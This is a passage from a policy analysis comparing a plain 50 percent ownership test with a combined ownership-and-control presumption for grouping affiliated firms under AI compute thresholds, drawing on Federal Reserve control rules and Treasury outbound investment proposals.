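A single threshold, such as 50 percent of the votes, is cheaper to apply than the combined rule. Both need an ownership chart and a signed statement, but the combined rule also needs someone who can read a budget approval and judge whether it is genuine, and a small provider may have nobody who can. The outbound investment rules that the Treasury proposed in October 2026, which would restrict American investment in certain foreign technology firms, pair a 50 percent ownership test with tests of control. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the proposed rules' wider ownership and control provisions to require a costlier and more thorough inquiry (*Treasury Department Releases Proposed Rule Significantly Expanding US Outbound Investment Restrictions*, 2026).

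The provider can avoid much of this work by first adding up the compute of every firm linked at 25 percent or more. If the total is below the threshold, it needs no evidence about those firms. A provider with 757 H100s or fewer and no other chips can skip the calculation, because even a customer that rented all of them would have only 11,984,824 TPP, which is below the threshold. This shortcut fails if the rule also counts what a customer rents elsewhere.

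A bright line is also more predictable, since a company can tell where it stands from its own share register. Under the combined rule, it can still do so when the stake is 50 percent or more, and usually when the stake is below 25 percent and it has checked the warning signs. Between those thresholds, it has to guess how the provider will judge its evidence. The Fed reduced a similar uncertainty by making its list of control presumptions nearly complete. According to Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations*, the Fed does not generally expect to find control unless an investor triggers one of the presumptions. A compute regulator could make the same commitment about its warning signs.

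A year after the 2025 tax law passed, Mondaq's *The Prohibited Foreign Entity (Or FEOC) Rules And Battery Storage* still called it unclear "in key respects". To avoid this, a compute rule should specify from the start whether it measures ownership by votes or value, on which date, and which documents are enough to rebut the presumption.

The presumption would affect investors most, since it gives them a reason to stop at 24.9 percent of a lab, whereas a 50 percent line would let them buy nearly half. When the Fed adopted its bands, Troutman (2020) expected them to have the most effect on community banks that depend on a few large investors, and thought they might discourage banks from investing in financial technology companies.

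Suppose a startup rents 40 H100s. Its founder owns 45 percent of it, and a company that rents 1,000 H100s owns 30 percent. The two companies' chips total 16,465,280 TPP, so the startup faces the full check even though its own chips total only 633,280 TPP. The investor is unaffected because it already exceeds the threshold. The startup must either send its budget approvals to the provider or accept the higher tier. If that tier requires the provider to refuse unverified customers, a delay in verification could stop the startup's work.

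The rule needs a transition period for existing stakes. Mondaq's *New Applicability Dates Of Proposed Section 892 Regulations* (2026) describes a proposed tax rule on foreign governments' investments. Its new control test would not apply to a stake a government already holds unless the government later buys enough new shares to gain control through those shares alone. For compute, a permanent exemption like this would let a group train new models for years under its old ownership. A grace period of about 90 days, the minimum in that proposal, would probably be enough.

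The combined rule also requires more confidential information. Under a plain 50 percent rule, the provider needs the share register. To rebut the presumption, a firm must hand over budgets, board minutes and employment contracts, perhaps to a provider that sells competing models. An outside auditor could read these documents and tell the provider only whether the presumption stands. The provider should also tell each firm its tier but not the total behind it, because the total could reveal how many chips an affiliate rents.

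The Fed's procedure is a useful model for deciding disputes. An investor that contests a preliminary finding of control submits its evidence in writing. This may include a description of every current and proposed relationship between the two companies and copies of their agreements, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). If the Fed's board then finds a controlling influence, it may order the investor to end the relationship or apply for approval to keep it, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

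A compute provider could make the first decision, since it has the user logs, but the customer should be able to appeal to a regulator because the provider lacks the Fed's independence. The provider has a financial reason to keep a good customer in the lighter tier and, if it also trains models, a reason to burden a rival. A regulator could also answer questions in advance. The Treasury's outbound proposal would offer confidential, non-binding feedback and publish anonymized guidance, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for comments, so the proposal was not in force in early December. A plain 50 percent rule would reduce disputes but not end them, because people would still disagree about who really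 owns the shares, as OFAC and GVA did over Kerimov's trust.

### Why not simply 50 percent?

The plain 50 percent rule probably misjudged one of the nine pairs, Tesla and SpaceX, and no other percentage would have corrected the error. American providers already have to check whether blocked persons own half of a customer, so they could reuse much of that ownership data. Every real pair that the presumption would catch seems to consist of separate firms, so the presumption would probably only add paperwork.

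The main reply is that those companies bought their stakes before any compute rule gave them a reason to stay below half. Once a 50 percent rule is public, more owners could hold just under half and still keep control, as P does with C. Under the plain rule, the provider would miss such cases, while the combined rule would at least require C to explain who approves its runs.

Still, nobody knows how many companies resemble C and how many resemble Moonshot. A regulator could find out by recording how many customers rebut the presumption. If almost all of them have done so after a year or two, it could remove the presumption and treat a stake of 25 to 50 percent as one more warning sign. Some owners might well restructure to take advantage of the change, so the regulator would have to keep watching for stakes just below 50 percent.

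### Why not control alone?

If the aim is to find who directs the training, a pure control test addresses that directly. Percentages measure it only indirectly, and owners can keep their stakes just below a threshold. California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act define affiliates by control without any percentage, and auditors apply a control test every year. The combined rule also makes the error of automatically merging the investment fund's weather-model and drug-discovery companies, which a test of who directs training would keep separate because the fund directs the research at neither.

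But the accounting definition of control would also merge those companies if it applied to the fund. Avoiding that error would require judging who actually directs each group of customers, and the people judging would often disagree. In 2023, British courts interpreted the same words about control differently within six weeks. The Fed had decades of experience and full access to banks' documents, but still replaced much of its case-by-case approach with a table. A compute provider would have less time, less access to documents and a commercial interest in the result.

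The combined rule confines that judgment to firms without a majority owner and firms that show a warning sign. A rule-maker worried about investment funds could add one exception and let a majority-owned firm rebut the merge if its owner is a fund with no AI business of its own. The provider would then have to keep checking for shared staff, shared data and transfers of model weights among the fund's companies, because the fund could use its votes to start a joint project at any time.
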